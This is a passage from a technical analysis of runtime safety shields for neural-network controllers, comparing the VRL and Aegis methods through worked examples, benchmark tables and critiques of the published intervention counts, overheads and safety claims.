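All these proofs assume that the plant starts in a safe state. That assumption can fail if someone switches the shield on while the plant is already moving, or if a disturbance exceeds the model's bounds. If the network's action then leads back into φ, VRL's shield accepts it and the guarantee holds from then on. Otherwise the shield calls P. If P has several branches, it reaches its "abort" line. If it has only one, it returns its usual action, which the proof does not cover.

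Aborting makes sense for ordinary software but not for a quadcopter in the air, because sending no command still affects its flight. The designer therefore has to choose a fallback in advance.

The certificate often shows that P is also safe from some states outside φ. VRL's step condition requires that E never increase under P, so for any number c, a plant that starts with E ≤ c keeps E ≤ c. If c is smaller than every value E takes on the unsafe states, the plant never becomes unsafe. In the earlier one-variable example, where s′ = 0.9s and E = s² − 2, every unsafe state has E ≥ 2. The state s = 1.9 lies outside φ, but E is only 1.61 there, so P keeps the system safe.

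A designer can compute the smallest value of E on the unsafe states before deployment and store it with the shield. The shield can then use P from any state where E is below that value. It could also use this larger region for its ordinary test, which would allow more of the network's actions without adding computation per step. This works only if the step condition holds throughout the larger region, so the designer needs to check whether the solver proved that.

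Where E is too high for this argument, the shield can simulate P from the current state and check whether the path returns to φ. If the plant model has no disturbances, one simulation is enough, because it starts from one known state instead of a continuum of possible ones. If the simulated path becomes unsafe, using P is no longer justified, and the shield needs an emergency action specific to the plant, such as full braking or cutting the motor.

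## Replacing the polynomial test with a linear one

VRL's shield predicts the next state and evaluates at least one polynomial at every step. The Aegis shield does neither. It computes what a verified linear program would do in the current state, and it replaces the network's command if the two differ by more than a fixed threshold. For the pendulum, Shi and colleagues obtained this shield:

```
def shield(eta, omega, c):                    # c = the network's command
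    K = -1.91256926*eta + 0.98893131*omega    # the program's command
    if abs(c - K) > 0.21988415:
        return K
    return c
```

The quadcopter also has two state variables, so its Aegis shield has the same form, with two coefficients and a threshold. VRL's quadcopter shield needs a degree-4 polynomial with up to 15 coefficients, as well as the plant model and the program. The difference grows with the size of the plant. With seven state variables, a degree-4 polynomial has 330 coefficients and a linear formula has seven.

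Shi and colleagues also tried to simplify VRL directly by setting the degree of its certificates to 1, but the synthesis never converged. It could not have succeeded, because no certificate of odd degree works when the limits form a box.

### Estimating a linear plant model

Aegis starts by approximating the plant with a linear model, f(s, c) ≈ As + Bc, where A and B are constant matrices. To find an entry of A, it moves one state variable up and down by a small amount ε and measures how much the plant's response changes:

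A_ij ≈ (f_i(s₀ + εe_j, c₀) − f_i(s₀ − εe_j, c₀)) / 2ε

Here f_i is the i-th component of the response, and e_j is a vector that changes only the j-th state variable. The entries of B come from changing the commands in the same way. The pendulum, with two state variables and one command, needs six evaluations of f.

The user doesn't have to know the equations but in practice needs a simulator, because Shi and colleagues set ε to 1.49 × 10⁻¹⁰, a change too small for any ordinary sensor on a physical plant to detect.

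A linear model is accurate only near the state where Aegis computes it. The Duffing oscillator's restoring force, −x − x³, has a slope of −1 at x = 0 and −19.75 at x = 2.5. A model built at x = 2.5 would be wrong even there, because As + Bc has no constant term. The model would give a force of −19.75 × 2.5, or about −49, while the true force is about −18. The method works best at an *equilibrium*, a state and command at which nothing changes. Shi and colleagues used random start states but still measured very small errors on their eight systems, which suggests that those systems are nearly linear in the range tested.

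### The linear-quadratic regulator

Given the linear model, Aegis computes its first controller with LQR, which minimizes this total cost over unlimited time:

J = Σ (sᵀQs + cᵀRc)

The user chooses the matrices Q and R. Q sets the penalty for being away from the target state, and R sets the penalty for effort. For a linear plant, the best controller is a linear formula, c = −Ks, where K comes from solving the Riccati equation.

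Take the plant s′ = s + 0.1a, with a cost of s² + 0.9a² per step. Starting from s = 1, three programs have these total costs:

| Program | Plant under the program | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| a = −0.5s | s′ = 0.95s | 12.6 |
| a = −s | s′ = 0.9s | 10.0 |
| a = −2s | s′ = 0.8s | 12.8 |

The weakest program leaves the plant away from zero for too long, and the strongest uses too much control effort. LQR returns a = −s, which has the lowest cost of any program.

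The objective function does not include the unsafe states, so the controller that minimizes it may let a plant with two or more variables overshoot a limit on its way to the target.

### Finding the start states that stay safe

Aegis therefore computes the *maximal output admissible set*, which contains every state from which the linear model, under the given controller, stays within the limits forever. Gilbert and Tan introduced these sets in 1991. The calculation uses linear programming, which finds the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints.

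An invented cart shows the steps. It has a position x and a velocity v, both of which must stay between −2 and 2. The plant is

- x′ = x + 0.5v
- v′ = v + a

Suppose the first controller is a = −0.5x − 0.5v.

1. From a state within the limits, the next position can be as high as 3. The calculation therefore keeps only states where |x + 0.5v| ≤ 2.
2. From those states, the position after two steps is 0.75x + 0.75v, which can still reach 2.25. The calculation adds the constraint |0.75x + 0.75v| ≤ 2.
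3. From the remaining states, the position after three steps is at most 1.75 and the velocity at most 1.5. Both are within the limits, so the calculation stops.

It can stop there because every state that stays safe for two steps also stays safe for a third. After one step, the cart is again in a state that stays safe for two steps, so the same argument applies at every later step. Gilbert and Tan showed that the calculation always finishes if the controller brings the plant to rest, the limits are bounded, and the resting state is strictly inside them. Shi and colleagues say Aegis can't build a shield if the calculation doesn't finish, but this never happened in their experiments.

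If the cart can start anywhere with |x| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 2, the corner (1, 2) is outside the admissible set. From there the position goes to 2 and then to 2.25. This counterexample is more informative than VRL's because the admissible set is exact for the linear model, so every start state outside it leads to a violation that the user can replay.

### Refining the controller

When the set leaves out some start states, Aegis simulates the controller from those states. It adjusts the coefficients with a two-sided search like VRL's, scored by reward, and recomputes the set. It repeats this until the set contains every start state.

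For the cart, braking harder is enough. Under a = −0.5x − 0.8v, a cart that starts at (1, 2) reaches a position of 2 and then moves back to 1.95. The new admissible set contains the whole start box.

The refinement depends on a reward that favors staying within the limits. Shi and colleagues assume that environments are usually designed this way, but not all are. Xiong and Jagannathan's pendulum task, for example, gave extra reward for staying in motion, and refining a controller with that reward could increase the pendulum's swings. A poor reward can't make the loop accept an unsafe program, because the admissible set must still contain every start state, but it can keep the loop from finishing.

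### Choosing the threshold

The last step is to choose the threshold, λ. A low threshold keeps the plant close to what the verified program would do but overrides the network often. A high threshold leaves the network more freedom, including the freedom to make dangerous mistakes. Aegis looks for the λ that minimizes

log(V + 1) − V* / (I + 1)

V is the number of safety violations in simulated runs, I is the number of interventions, and V* is the number of those interventions that prevented a violation.

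Each evaluation requires many runs of the network and shield together, so Aegis uses *Bayesian optimization* to limit the number of evaluations. It fits a statistical model to the thresholds it has tried and their scores. The model predicts the score of each untried threshold and how uncertain that prediction is. Aegis then tries the threshold with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far.

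The formula doesn't treat safety as a strict requirement. Consider two thresholds, with natural logarithms:

| Violations | Interventions | Necessary interventions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | −0.28 |

Lower scores are better, so the search would choose the threshold that allowed one violation. This can't happen with two or more violations, because log 3 is greater than 1 and the other term never exceeds 1. The final Aegis shields had no violations in Shi and colleagues' tests, so the flaw did no visible harm there. It would still be safer to reject every threshold that allows a violation and then compare the rest by their share of necessary interventions.

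### The pendulum's numbers

Shi and colleagues' pendulum has the same start states as VRL's, but its angle η must stay within 30 degrees and its velocity ω within 30 degrees per second. LQR first gave the program −1.9018η + 0.9998ω. According to the paper, the start state with both variables at 20 lay outside this program's admissible set. After several refinements, the program became −1.9126η + 0.9889ω, whose admissible set contains every start state. The search then set the threshold at 0.2199.

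The plant model printed with this example doesn't reproduce that history. Its matrices are

```
A = [ 1.9027   -1 ]        B = [ 1 ]
    [ 1         0 ]            [ 0 ]
```

According to the text, As + Bc is the rate of change of the state. If so, neither program is safe. Starting from the corner where both variables are 20, the velocity passes 30 in about half a second with both the original and the refined coefficients.

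If As + Bc is instead the next state, both programs are safe from every start state and the refinement was unnecessary. The software almost certainly used this second reading, because under it LQR weights of 1 on each state variable and 0.0005 on the command give the printed starting coefficients to all eight decimal places.

Another problem with the second reading is that, without any command, the modeled pendulum swings around zero like a pendulum hanging down, instead of falling over. The example shows how the steps of Aegis fit together, but the printed numbers aren't a proof for an inverted pendulum.

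### What Aegis proves and what it tests

Aegis proves that the linear program, acting alone in the linear model, keeps the plant safe from every start state. But the shield usually leaves the network in control, and the network may take the plant outside the admissible set. The proof then no longer applies, even if the shield switches to the program immediately.

Only the threshold limits what the network can do, and Aegis chooses it from simulated violations. Shi and colleagues do not prove that the network and shield are safe together, and they note that a threshold set too high may let unsafe commands through. They found no violations in 1,000 runs per system, but test runs cannot prove that a network is safe, with or without a shield. Their claim that the systems remain safe at all times therefore goes beyond their evidence.

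A violation can occur with the refined cart even though its program is safe from every start state. Suppose the threshold is 0.22, and at (1, 2) the network's command is 0.22 higher than the program's. The shield accepts this command, and the next state is (2, 0.12). One step later the position is 2.06, which is over the limit, whatever the next command is. Simulated runs could easily miss this if few start near that corner or the network rarely errs in that direction.

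Aegis also tunes its threshold for a particular network. VRL's guarantee would hold for any network, but a new network could stay within the old Aegis threshold and still push the plant steadily toward a limit. Anyone who retrains or replaces the network would have to tune the threshold again, even if the plant hasn't changed.

A shield with badly chosen thresholds can be worse than no shield, even when its program is verified. In Shi and colleagues' ablation study, which removed one part of Aegis at a time, an average of 117 runs in 1,000 became unsafe with a verified program and random thresholds, compared with 79 for the networks without a shield.

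This result probably comes from thresholds in the middle of the range. A threshold of zero gives the program complete control, and a very high one gives the network complete control. An average above 79 suggests that some thresholds in between produced a mixture less safe than the network alone. The random thresholds also led to about twice as many interventions as the tuned ones (642 compared with 313). Tuning the threshold wasn't enough by itself, since an unrefined LQR program with a tuned threshold had 43 unsafe runs.

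### Treating the gap as a disturbance

Under the Aegis rule, the command that reaches the plant is always K + w, where K is the program's command and |w| ≤ λ, whatever the network proposes. This makes a proof possible, because the proof can ignore the network and treat w as a disturbance that could take any value in that range at every step.

The one-variable plant from the LQR example illustrates this (the illustration is not from the Aegis paper). Under a = −s + w, it becomes

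s′ = 0.9s + 0.1w, with |w| ≤ 0.22

If |s| ≤ 0.22, then |s′| is at most 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.22, so the plant never leaves this interval under any network. The same calculation works for any wider interval, such as |s| ≤ 1.

A threshold of 3 would be too high if the unsafe states were those with |s| ≥ 2. A network that always kept w at 3 would pull the plant toward s = 3. Starting from s = 1, s would pass 2 on the seventh step, and the shield would never intervene.

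In 1998, Kolmanovsky and Gilbert gave a general method for this by extending admissible sets to plants with bounded disturbances. At each step, the calculation takes the room left within the limits and subtracts the worst effect of all disturbances up to that step. For the refined cart, the position two steps after the corner (1, 2) is 1.95 + 0.5w, so the threshold can be at most 0.1. Every later step leaves more room. With a threshold of 0.1, the cart is provably safe from every start state with any network.

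Tube-based model predictive control, which Mayne, Seron and Raković described in 2005, uses a similar calculation. It plans the plant's path as if there were no disturbances and keeps that path far enough from the limits to leave room for every possible deviation.

For the pendulum model that Shi and colleagues print, read as giving the next state directly, the proof is short. With angles in radians, 20 degrees is 0.349. If both variables are within 0.349, the next angle is at most

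0.021 × 0.349 + 0.220 = 0.227

The next value of ω equals the current η, so it is also within 0.349. The plant therefore never leaves the start box, whatever the network outputs. The same argument would work for thresholds up to about 0.51, more than twice Aegis's. In this model, a proof would have allowed a more permissive shield than testing produced.

Aegis could calculate the highest provable threshold first, then use Bayesian optimization to search only below it. On a plant like the cart, the shield would intervene more often, because that limit is lower there. If the plant isn't linear, w also has to cover the difference between the model and the plant, which lowers the limit further.

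Another way to get a guarantee is to change the rule for switching between controllers. *Multi-CALF* (Malaniya, Bolychev and colleagues, 2025) combines a reinforcement learning policy with one that has formal stability guarantees, choosing between them by their relative improvements in estimated value. They prove that the combined policy reaches a goal set with a known probability, and they bound how far the system can deviate before it does. This probabilistic guarantee is weaker than a proof that covers every disturbance within the threshold.

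### A linear test that keeps VRL's proof

Aegis computes the admissible set during synthesis but doesn't use it at run time. That set is an inductive invariant under the linear program, so VRL's override rule works with it unchanged. For the refined cart, the test consists of three linear conditions on the predicted next state:

|x′| ≤ 2, |v′| ≤ 2 and |x′ + 0.5v′| ≤ 2

This shield needs a prediction at each step, which Aegis avoids, but it needs no high-degree polynomial and no threshold. In the linear model it has the same guarantee as VRL. Shi and colleagues did not test such a variant.

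The set test also allows a different gap in each state, whereas a single threshold has to be low enough for the worst one:

| Cart's state (x, v) | Gap the set test allows | Gap a threshold of 0.1 allows |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2 to +2 | −0.1 to +0.1 |
| (1, 0) | −1.5 to +2.5 | −0.1 to +0.1 |
| (1, 2) | −1.9 to +0.1 | −0.1 to +0.1 |

At (1, 2), the set test lets the network brake much harder than the program but hardly lets it accelerate. The threshold is the same in both directions, and in the middle of the range it rejects safe commands.

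Shi and colleagues' shields make about a third fewer interventions than VRL's on average, which the paper attributes to comparing the two commands directly instead of using a polynomial fitted around the safe states. The cart shows that this explanation can't hold for every plant. A network that stays near the target but often disagrees with the program would trigger a threshold far more often than a set test. Zhu and colleagues report that their shield never interrupted the network on the 90-degree pendulum, even though the invariant was much smaller than the limits allowed. Aegis does better when the invariant is small and the network usually agrees with the program, because a set test may reject harmless commands near the invariant's edge that a tuned threshold accepts.

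## Measuring how often the shield intervenes and what it costs

Simulation can show whether a set test or a threshold works better for a particular network. The comparison requires runs of the network with the shield, runs of the network alone to tell whether the shield prevented anything, and runs of the program alone to tell whether the network was worth keeping.

### A measurement procedure

```
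for s0 in starts:                      # the same 1,000 states throughout
    record(run(s0, network))
    record(run(s0, program))
    s = s0
    for step in range(5000):
        a = network(s)
        b = shield(s, a)
        if b != a:
            interventions += 1
            if becomes_unsafe(s, network, 5000 - step):
                necessary += 1
        s = plant_model(s, b)
```

For each run, the tester records whether the plant entered an unsafe state and how many steps it took to settle. If the model includes random disturbances, all runs from one start state should use the same ones. The tester should measure running time in a separate pass, because the extra simulations inside `becomes_unsafe` slow the runs down.

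That function copies the simulation at the moment of an intervention and lets the network control the copy, without the shield, for the rest of the run. If the copy becomes unsafe, the intervention was necessary. Checking every intervention this way takes a lot of computation when they are common. VRL's 18-variable oscillator had 93,703 interventions, and if they were spread evenly over the runs, the copies would take about 230 million steps, compared with 5 million for the shielded runs. A random sample of 400 interventions would estimate the share that was necessary to within about 5 percentage points, provided it took only a few from any one run, since neighbouring interventions tend to be alike.

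Shi and colleagues define a necessary intervention as one that prevents a violation, but this doesn't specify whether the shield stays off in the copy after the rejected action. Suppose a network without a shield would push a pendulum past its limit at step 100, and a cautious shield starts overriding it at step 60. If the shield stays off in the copy, the pendulum passes its limit, so the override at step 60 counts as necessary. If the shield is off for only that one action, it probably keeps the pendulum within its limit afterward, and the same override counts as unnecessary. The first test shows whether the network would have caused a violation on its own, while the second shows whether the shield could have intervened later. Both tests are reasonable, but their results can't be compared with each other.

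The number of necessary interventions may also differ from the number of runs in which the network fails without the shield. Shi and colleagues point out that an intervention changes the plant's path, and the new path may lead to dangers that the old one would have avoided.

### What zero unsafe runs in 1,000 supports

A system that fails in 0.3 percent of its runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing 1,000 runs safely. A clean test of 1,000 runs, meaning one with no failures, therefore gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 0.3 percent on the failure rate per run. For n clean runs the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that a system fails less than once in a million runs would take about three million clean runs.

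The bound applies only to runs like those in the test. VRL's runs last 50 seconds each, so 1,000 of them cover about 14 hours of operation. If the risk were constant over time, a test with no failures would still be compatible with one failure every 4.6 hours.

Testing with and without the shield from the same start states is more informative than using fresh ones. A network that fails in 0.2 percent of runs has about one chance in seven of completing 1,000 fresh runs safely without a shield, so a clean result with the shield would be weak evidence that the shield had helped. If the tester instead reruns the exact start states from which the network failed, and the shielded system stays safe, the shield must be the cause.

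This bound matters more for Aegis than for VRL. For VRL, simulation mainly checks for software mistakes, such as a wrongly copied coefficient. For Aegis, whose threshold has no proof, the clean runs are the main evidence of safety. Shi and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and report an average of zero violations, which implies 10,000 clean runs per system and lowers the bound to about 0.03 percent. If each repetition built a new shield, though, the lower bound applies to Aegis shields for that system in general, and the bound for any single shield is still 0.3 percent.

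### VRL's results on fifteen benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues ran each benchmark 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, or 5 million steps per benchmark. The table shows their intervention counts as a share of those steps. Overhead is the extra running time compared with the same network without a shield.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs, network alone | Interventions | Share of steps | Overhead | Steps to settle, shielded | Steps to settle, program alone |
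|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.37% | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| DC motor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.03% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Tape | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.63% | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Magnetic pointer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.92% | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Suspension | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.71% | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Biology | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.23% | 2,464 | 2,599 |
| Data centre cooling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.69% | 14.6 | 40.1 |
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 0.0037% | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
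| Pendulum, 23-degree limit | 60 | 65 | 0.0013% | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| CartPole | 47 | 1,799 | 0.036% | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving | 61 | 236 | 0.0047% | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 0.0013% | 8.65% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 0.0002% | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 8-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 0.022% | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 1.9% | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

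The first seven benchmarks provide little evidence about how well the shield protects a system. Their networks never failed, so the 0.3 percent bound holds for them with or without a shield. Five of the benchmarks are simple linear systems, and the other two model blood sugar in diabetic patients and a set of three server racks. The shield made no needless interventions in 35 million steps on these benchmarks, which shows that it can leave a well-behaved network alone.

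On the other eight, the networks failed in between 8 and 371 runs, and the shield prevented every failure. Zhu and colleagues describe the interventions on the quadcopter, pendulum and CartPole as a remarkably low percentage of all simulation steps. That percentage depends heavily on run length. The shielded pendulum settles after 44.2 steps on average, so it spends about 99 percent of each run in a steady state, where even a poor network has little opportunity to fail. If all 65 interventions came before the pendulum settled, the shield acted on about 0.15 percent of the steps in that period, more than a hundred times the rate in the table. For the quadcopter, the same calculation gives 2.6 percent instead of 0.0037 percent.

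Counts per run avoid this problem. The pendulum's shield intervened about once every 15 runs, CartPole's nearly twice per run, and the oscillator's 94 times per run.

The table also gives a lower limit on the share of necessary interventions, if the shielded and unshielded runs began from the same states. Until the shield first acts, a shielded run is identical to the network's own. So in every run that the network would have failed, the first intervention must have been necessary, at least when the test leaves the shield off for the rest of the copy. At least 182 of the 185 interventions on the quadcopter were therefore necessary, and at least 60 of the 65 on the pendulum. On these two systems, replacing one or two actions, each lasting a hundredth of a second, was usually enough to prevent a failure. For CartPole, the limit is only 47 of 1,799, which leaves open whether the other 1,752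 were necessary.

### Clusters on the platoon and the oscillator

The eight-car platoon had 1,080 interventions and 40 unsafe runs, or 27 interventions per unsafe run. The ratio is this high because of the consecutive overrides described earlier. If all the interventions fell in the 40 runs that would have failed, the program was in control for about a quarter of a second in each, on average.

Counting single steps therefore exaggerates the number of dangerous events. Reporting *episodes* as well would help, for instance by treating interventions less than 0.1 seconds apart as one. The platoon would probably have close to 40 episodes. Episodes are also better for statistical analysis, because 27 overrides in a row are not 27 independent observations.

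On the oscillator, the shield intervened about 250 times for each unsafe run. Zhu and colleagues examined the unsafe runs of the network on its own and found that 74 percent of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision. They attribute the rest to the penalty for unsafe states described earlier. By this count, about 69,300 interventions were effective and 24,400 were not. Even without the needless interventions, the shield would have had to act on 1.4 percent of all steps, so reducing interventions depends mostly on training the network better.

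### What makes a shield slow

The oscillator's shield intervened on only 1.9 percent of steps, too few to account for its overhead of 21.31 percent, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its large number of interventions. Most of the other shields added between 3 and 9 percent, so the oscillator's added at least 12 points more. To account for those 12 points, each intervention would have to take more than six times as long as an entire ordinary step, but it adds only one linear formula with 18 variables.

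The polynomial is a more likely cause, because the shield evaluates it at every step whether or not it intervenes. With 18 variables and degree 4, it can have up to 7,315 terms. The eight-car platoon's polynomial is about two thirds as long, but the platoon's network has roughly six times as many weights, so the shield takes up a smaller share of the total running time. Any shield adds a smaller percentage of overhead to a larger, slower network.

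For small systems, evaluating the polynomials can't account for most of the overhead. The pendulum's three polynomials have at most 45 terms between them, while one evaluation of its network takes nearly 49,000 multiplications. Based on those counts, the shield's overhead should be less than 1 percent, but it was 9.65 percent. The rest presumably comes from predicting the next state and from the fixed time it takes to call another function in the test software. A compiled version on a real controller might have much lower overhead.

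An average also doesn't show whether the slowest step finishes in time, which matters most for a controller with a fixed time step. A shield that adds 20 percent to the computing time is harmless if the network takes 4 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond step, but it makes every step late if the network takes 9 milliseconds. The tester should therefore record the longest time for a single step on the actual hardware.

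### Degree 4 or degree 8

A polynomial of higher degree can describe a larger safe region, so the shield can intervene less often, but it takes longer to evaluate. Zhu and colleagues measured both effects on three benchmarks. The intervention shares assume 5 million steps, as before, and the table omits degrees for which the solver found no invariant within two hours.

| Benchmark | Degree | Interventions | Share of steps | Overhead |
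|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 40,542 | 0.81% | 7.82% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 30,787 | 0.62% | 8.79% |
| Self-driving | 4 | 128,851 | 2.6% | 6.97% |
| Self-driving | 8 | 123,671 | 2.5% | 26.85% |
| 8-car platoon | 2 | 43,952 | 0.88% | 8.36% |
| 8-car platoon | 4 | 37,990 | 0.76% | 9.19% |

On the pendulum, degree 8 reduced interventions by about a quarter and added one percentage point of overhead, which is worthwhile if the hardware has time to spare. On the self-driving car, it reduced interventions by 4 percent and nearly quadrupled the overhead. The difference probably comes from the number of polynomial terms, which rises from 15 to 45 for the pendulum's two variables and from 70 to 495 for the car's four. The platoon doesn't fit this explanation, because its polynomial could grow from 153 terms to 4,845, yet its overhead rose by less than a percentage point. Many of the coefficients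 may have been zero.

The intervention counts in the degree test are far higher than those in the main results. At degree 4, the main table has 65 interventions for the pendulum, 236 for the self-driving car and 1,080 for the eight-car platoon. The degree test has about 620 times as many for the pendulum, 550 times as many for the car and 35 times as many for the platoon. The conference paper and the preprint contain the same numbers, and neither explains why the counts differ so much between the two tests.

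More runs can't fully explain the difference, since they would have multiplied all three counts by about the same factor. The overheads at degree 4 also differ, some higher and some lower. The degree test may have used different networks or stricter limits. Zhu and colleagues trained larger networks for their tests of changed environments, where the pendulum's shields also intervened thousands of times.

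Shi and colleagues later measured VRL, also at degree 4, and their results are much closer to the main table. They counted 50 and 211 interventions on two versions of the pendulum, and 147 and 292 on two versions of the self-driving car. The main table is therefore the better guide to how often a VRL shield intervenes under ordinary conditions. The degree table is still useful for comparing degrees on the same benchmark, but not for predicting the number of interventions.

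### Aegis and VRL on eight systems

Shi and colleagues built both kinds of shield for eight systems and tested them in the same way, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. The networks alone averaged 79 unsafe runs, and both kinds of shield reduced this to zero.

| System | Interventions, VRL | Interventions, Aegis | Added time, VRL | Added time, Aegis | Synthesis, VRL | Synthesis, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
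| Quadcopter | 296 | 232 | 1.38 s | 0.60 s | 28 s | 14 s |
| Pendulum 1 | 50 | 45 | 2.07 s | 0.71 s | 439 s | 85 s |
| Pendulum 2 | 211 | 120 | 2.45 s | 1.12 s | 676 s | 254 s |
| Cart-pole 1 | 1,941 | 1,133 | 2.81 s | 1.31 s | 395 s | 118 s |
| Cart-pole 2 | 826 | 690 | 1.93 s | 1.48 s | 503 s | 222 s |
| Self-driving 1 | 147 | 127 | 2.45 s | 1.82 s | 281 s | 43 s |
| Self-driving 2 | 292 | 139 | 3.48 s | 1.04 s | 226 s | 46 s |
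| 4-car platoon | 18 | 17 | 5.47 s | 2.16 s | 149 s | 117 s |
| Average | 473 | 313 | 2.76 s | 1.28 s | 337 s | 112 s |

The paper's summary of its intervention results gives Aegis's average count as 384, but the correct average across all eight systems is 313. The 384 figure is left over from an earlier version with only four systems, and is the average for those four (the quadcopter and the first version of each of the pendulum, cart-pole and self-driving car).

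The shield intervened less with Aegis than with VRL on every system, but the first cart-pole accounts for more than 60 percent of the total reduction. On four of the eight systems the reduction was less than 17 percent, and on the platoon it was a single intervention. The average reduction of 160 interventions per system amounts to one fewer in every six 50-second runs. Few operators would notice this on most of these systems, but they might on the first cart-pole, where the shield acted almost twice per run with VRL and about once with Aegis.

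The difference is unlikely to be luck, because on six systems all ten repetitions with Aegis produced a lower count than any repetition with VRL. The repetitions account for randomness in the tests and the synthesis, but they all use the same few plants, so they can't show that Aegis would also produce a lower count on a different kind of plant.

Repetition matters because VRL's intervention counts vary. For the quadcopter, Zhu and colleagues reported 185 interventions and Shi and colleagues reported 296. The unshielded network failed in 182 of 1,000 runs in both papers, which suggests that the two tests used the same network and perhaps the same start states. If so, most of the difference in interventions comes from the random search that fits the program or from changes in the software.

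Shi and colleagues also compared the share of interventions that were necessary, and found it 10.2 percent higher on average for Aegis than for VRL. They don't make clear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If VRL's share were 60 percent, Aegis's would be about 66 percent under the first reading and about 70 percent under the second.

The earlier version gave the added time as a percentage, which makes it easier to interpret. VRL's 1.38 seconds on the quadcopter was listed as 12.1 percent, so the test took about 11 seconds without a shield. That is far too short for 5 million evaluations of a large network, so the figure probably covers one run of 5,000 steps. If so, VRL's shields add about 0.55 milliseconds per step on average and Aegis's about 0.26. Both would fit easily into a 10-millisecond time step. Aegis's advantage matters for faster control loops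 or processors much slower than the test server.

Aegis's shields also used less memory, averaging 0.85 megabytes compared with 3.34. Most of that memory must hold supporting software, because the 15 coefficients of a pendulum polynomial take up only 120 bytes. For most of these systems, either shield could fit in a few kilobytes on a small embedded controller.

Aegis synthesized shields three times as fast as VRL, and its synthesis time stayed almost constant as the networks grew, while VRL's increased. The increase is more plausibly due to slower network queries, because the random search queries the network at every simulated step. Shi and colleagues suggest that harder constraint solving is the likely cause, but VRL's constraint solver uses the program and the plant model, not the network. Synthesis is done once, so saving under four minutes makes little difference unless the plant changes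 often and needs a new shield each time.

### What the shield costs in performance

VRL's results include no separate settling times for the network alone. But on the seven benchmarks where the shield never intervened, the shielded times are also the network's own, because the shield didn't change the network's path.

The network's speed advantage over the program varies by plant. On the DC motor, the program alone took 12.2 steps to settle and the network took 11.9, so an owner could discard the network and lose almost no speed. In the data centre, the program took 40.1 steps and the network 14.6. On the harder benchmarks, the shielded network also settled faster than the program, 3.5 times as fast on the self-driving car, but the results don't show how much the shield itself slowed the network.

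Shi and colleagues found that, averaged over their eight systems, the network alone took 13.3 steps to settle, the network with an Aegis shield took 23.6, and the program alone took 25.1. They conclude that networks are still needed for performance and that safety reduces stability, by which they mean how quickly the system settles. Taken at face value, the figures make a weaker case for shielding than that, because the shielded network keeps only 1.5 steps of the network's 11.8-step lead over the program. An owner might reasonably run the verified program alone and avoid the risk of relying on an unproven threshold.

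But such a large loss is hard to reconcile with so few interventions. The earlier version of the paper reports a similar test, whose caption mentions only the quadcopter. Settling took an average of 10.5 steps with the network alone, 15.75 with the shield and 19.3 with the program. The quadcopter's shield intervened 232 times in 1,000 runs, so at least 768 runs had no intervention and should have settled just as they would have without the shield. If the settling test used similar runs, the average delay of 5.25 steps must come entirely from the remaining 232 or fewer. Those runs would have been delayed by an average of at least 22.6 steps, which is more than the program's average settling time.

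The failed runs may explain the difference. A quadcopter that becomes unsafe may never settle, which leaves no settling time to include in the network's average. With the shield, the same run stays safe and is counted. If the network's average of 10.5 steps covers only the 818 runs it completed safely, the shielded average of 15.75 could result from the 182 rescued runs taking about 39 steps each. That seems believable for runs in which the network was about to fail, and it would mean that the shield added almost no steps to the successful runs.

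The published figures can't confirm this, and the same effect may or may not explain the average over eight systems. A better test would compare settling times only for start states from which both the shielded and the unshielded network settle, and report the rescued runs separately. Until then, the increase from 13.3 to 23.6 is best treated as an upper estimate of how much the shield lengthens settling time when the network is working well.

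### Rates in newer work

Intervention rates from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. The 2025 revision of Aegis gives eight, ranging from 0.0003 percent of steps on the platoon to 0.023 percent on the first cart-pole. By contrast, Goodall's shield for the one-legged robot overrode the network at every step.

The robot's score does not show this. The shielded robot earned 1,000 points, and Constrained Policy Optimization, which has no shield, earned an average of 1,005 while staying safe in 97.6 percent of cases. Someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that perfect safety had lowered the score by half a percent. Running the backup controller alone would have earned the same 1,000 points, which would have shown that the network contributed nothing.

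Goodall's running times also show how much the choice of runtime test matters. On a cart-pole, using a learned model with 1,000 data points, selecting one action took 0.75 seconds when the shield looked 5 steps ahead and 6.5 seconds when it looked 100 steps ahead. A method that draws 5,000 random samples took 6.9 and 116 seconds for the same two horizons. Even 0.75 seconds is more than a thousand times the estimated half a millisecond for VRL's polynomial test, although the machines differ and VRL relies on equations that Goodall's method has to learn. That delay may be acceptable for training in simulation, but it is too long to keep a real pole from falling.

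## Checking what the proof covers on the real plant

Almost every result so far comes from a simulator, which usually uses the same equations as the proof. If those equations are wrong, a shield can pass thousands of simulated runs and still fail on the real plant. The model can differ from the plant in how it represents time, disturbances, sensor errors and delays, and in the terms it approximates. The solver that finds the certificate also introduces rounding errors.

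### Discrete steps and continuous motion

Euler's method assumes that each variable changes at a constant rate during a step. If M is the largest second derivative of a variable during the step (for a position, its acceleration), the error after one step of length t is at most ½Mt².

With VRL's step of 0.01 seconds, ½t² is 0.00005. For the Duffing oscillator at (2.5, 2) under the second program's force of −2.48, Euler's method gives (2.520, 1.782) as the next state. The true next state is about (2.519, 1.781), so Euler's method is off by about 0.001 in both variables.

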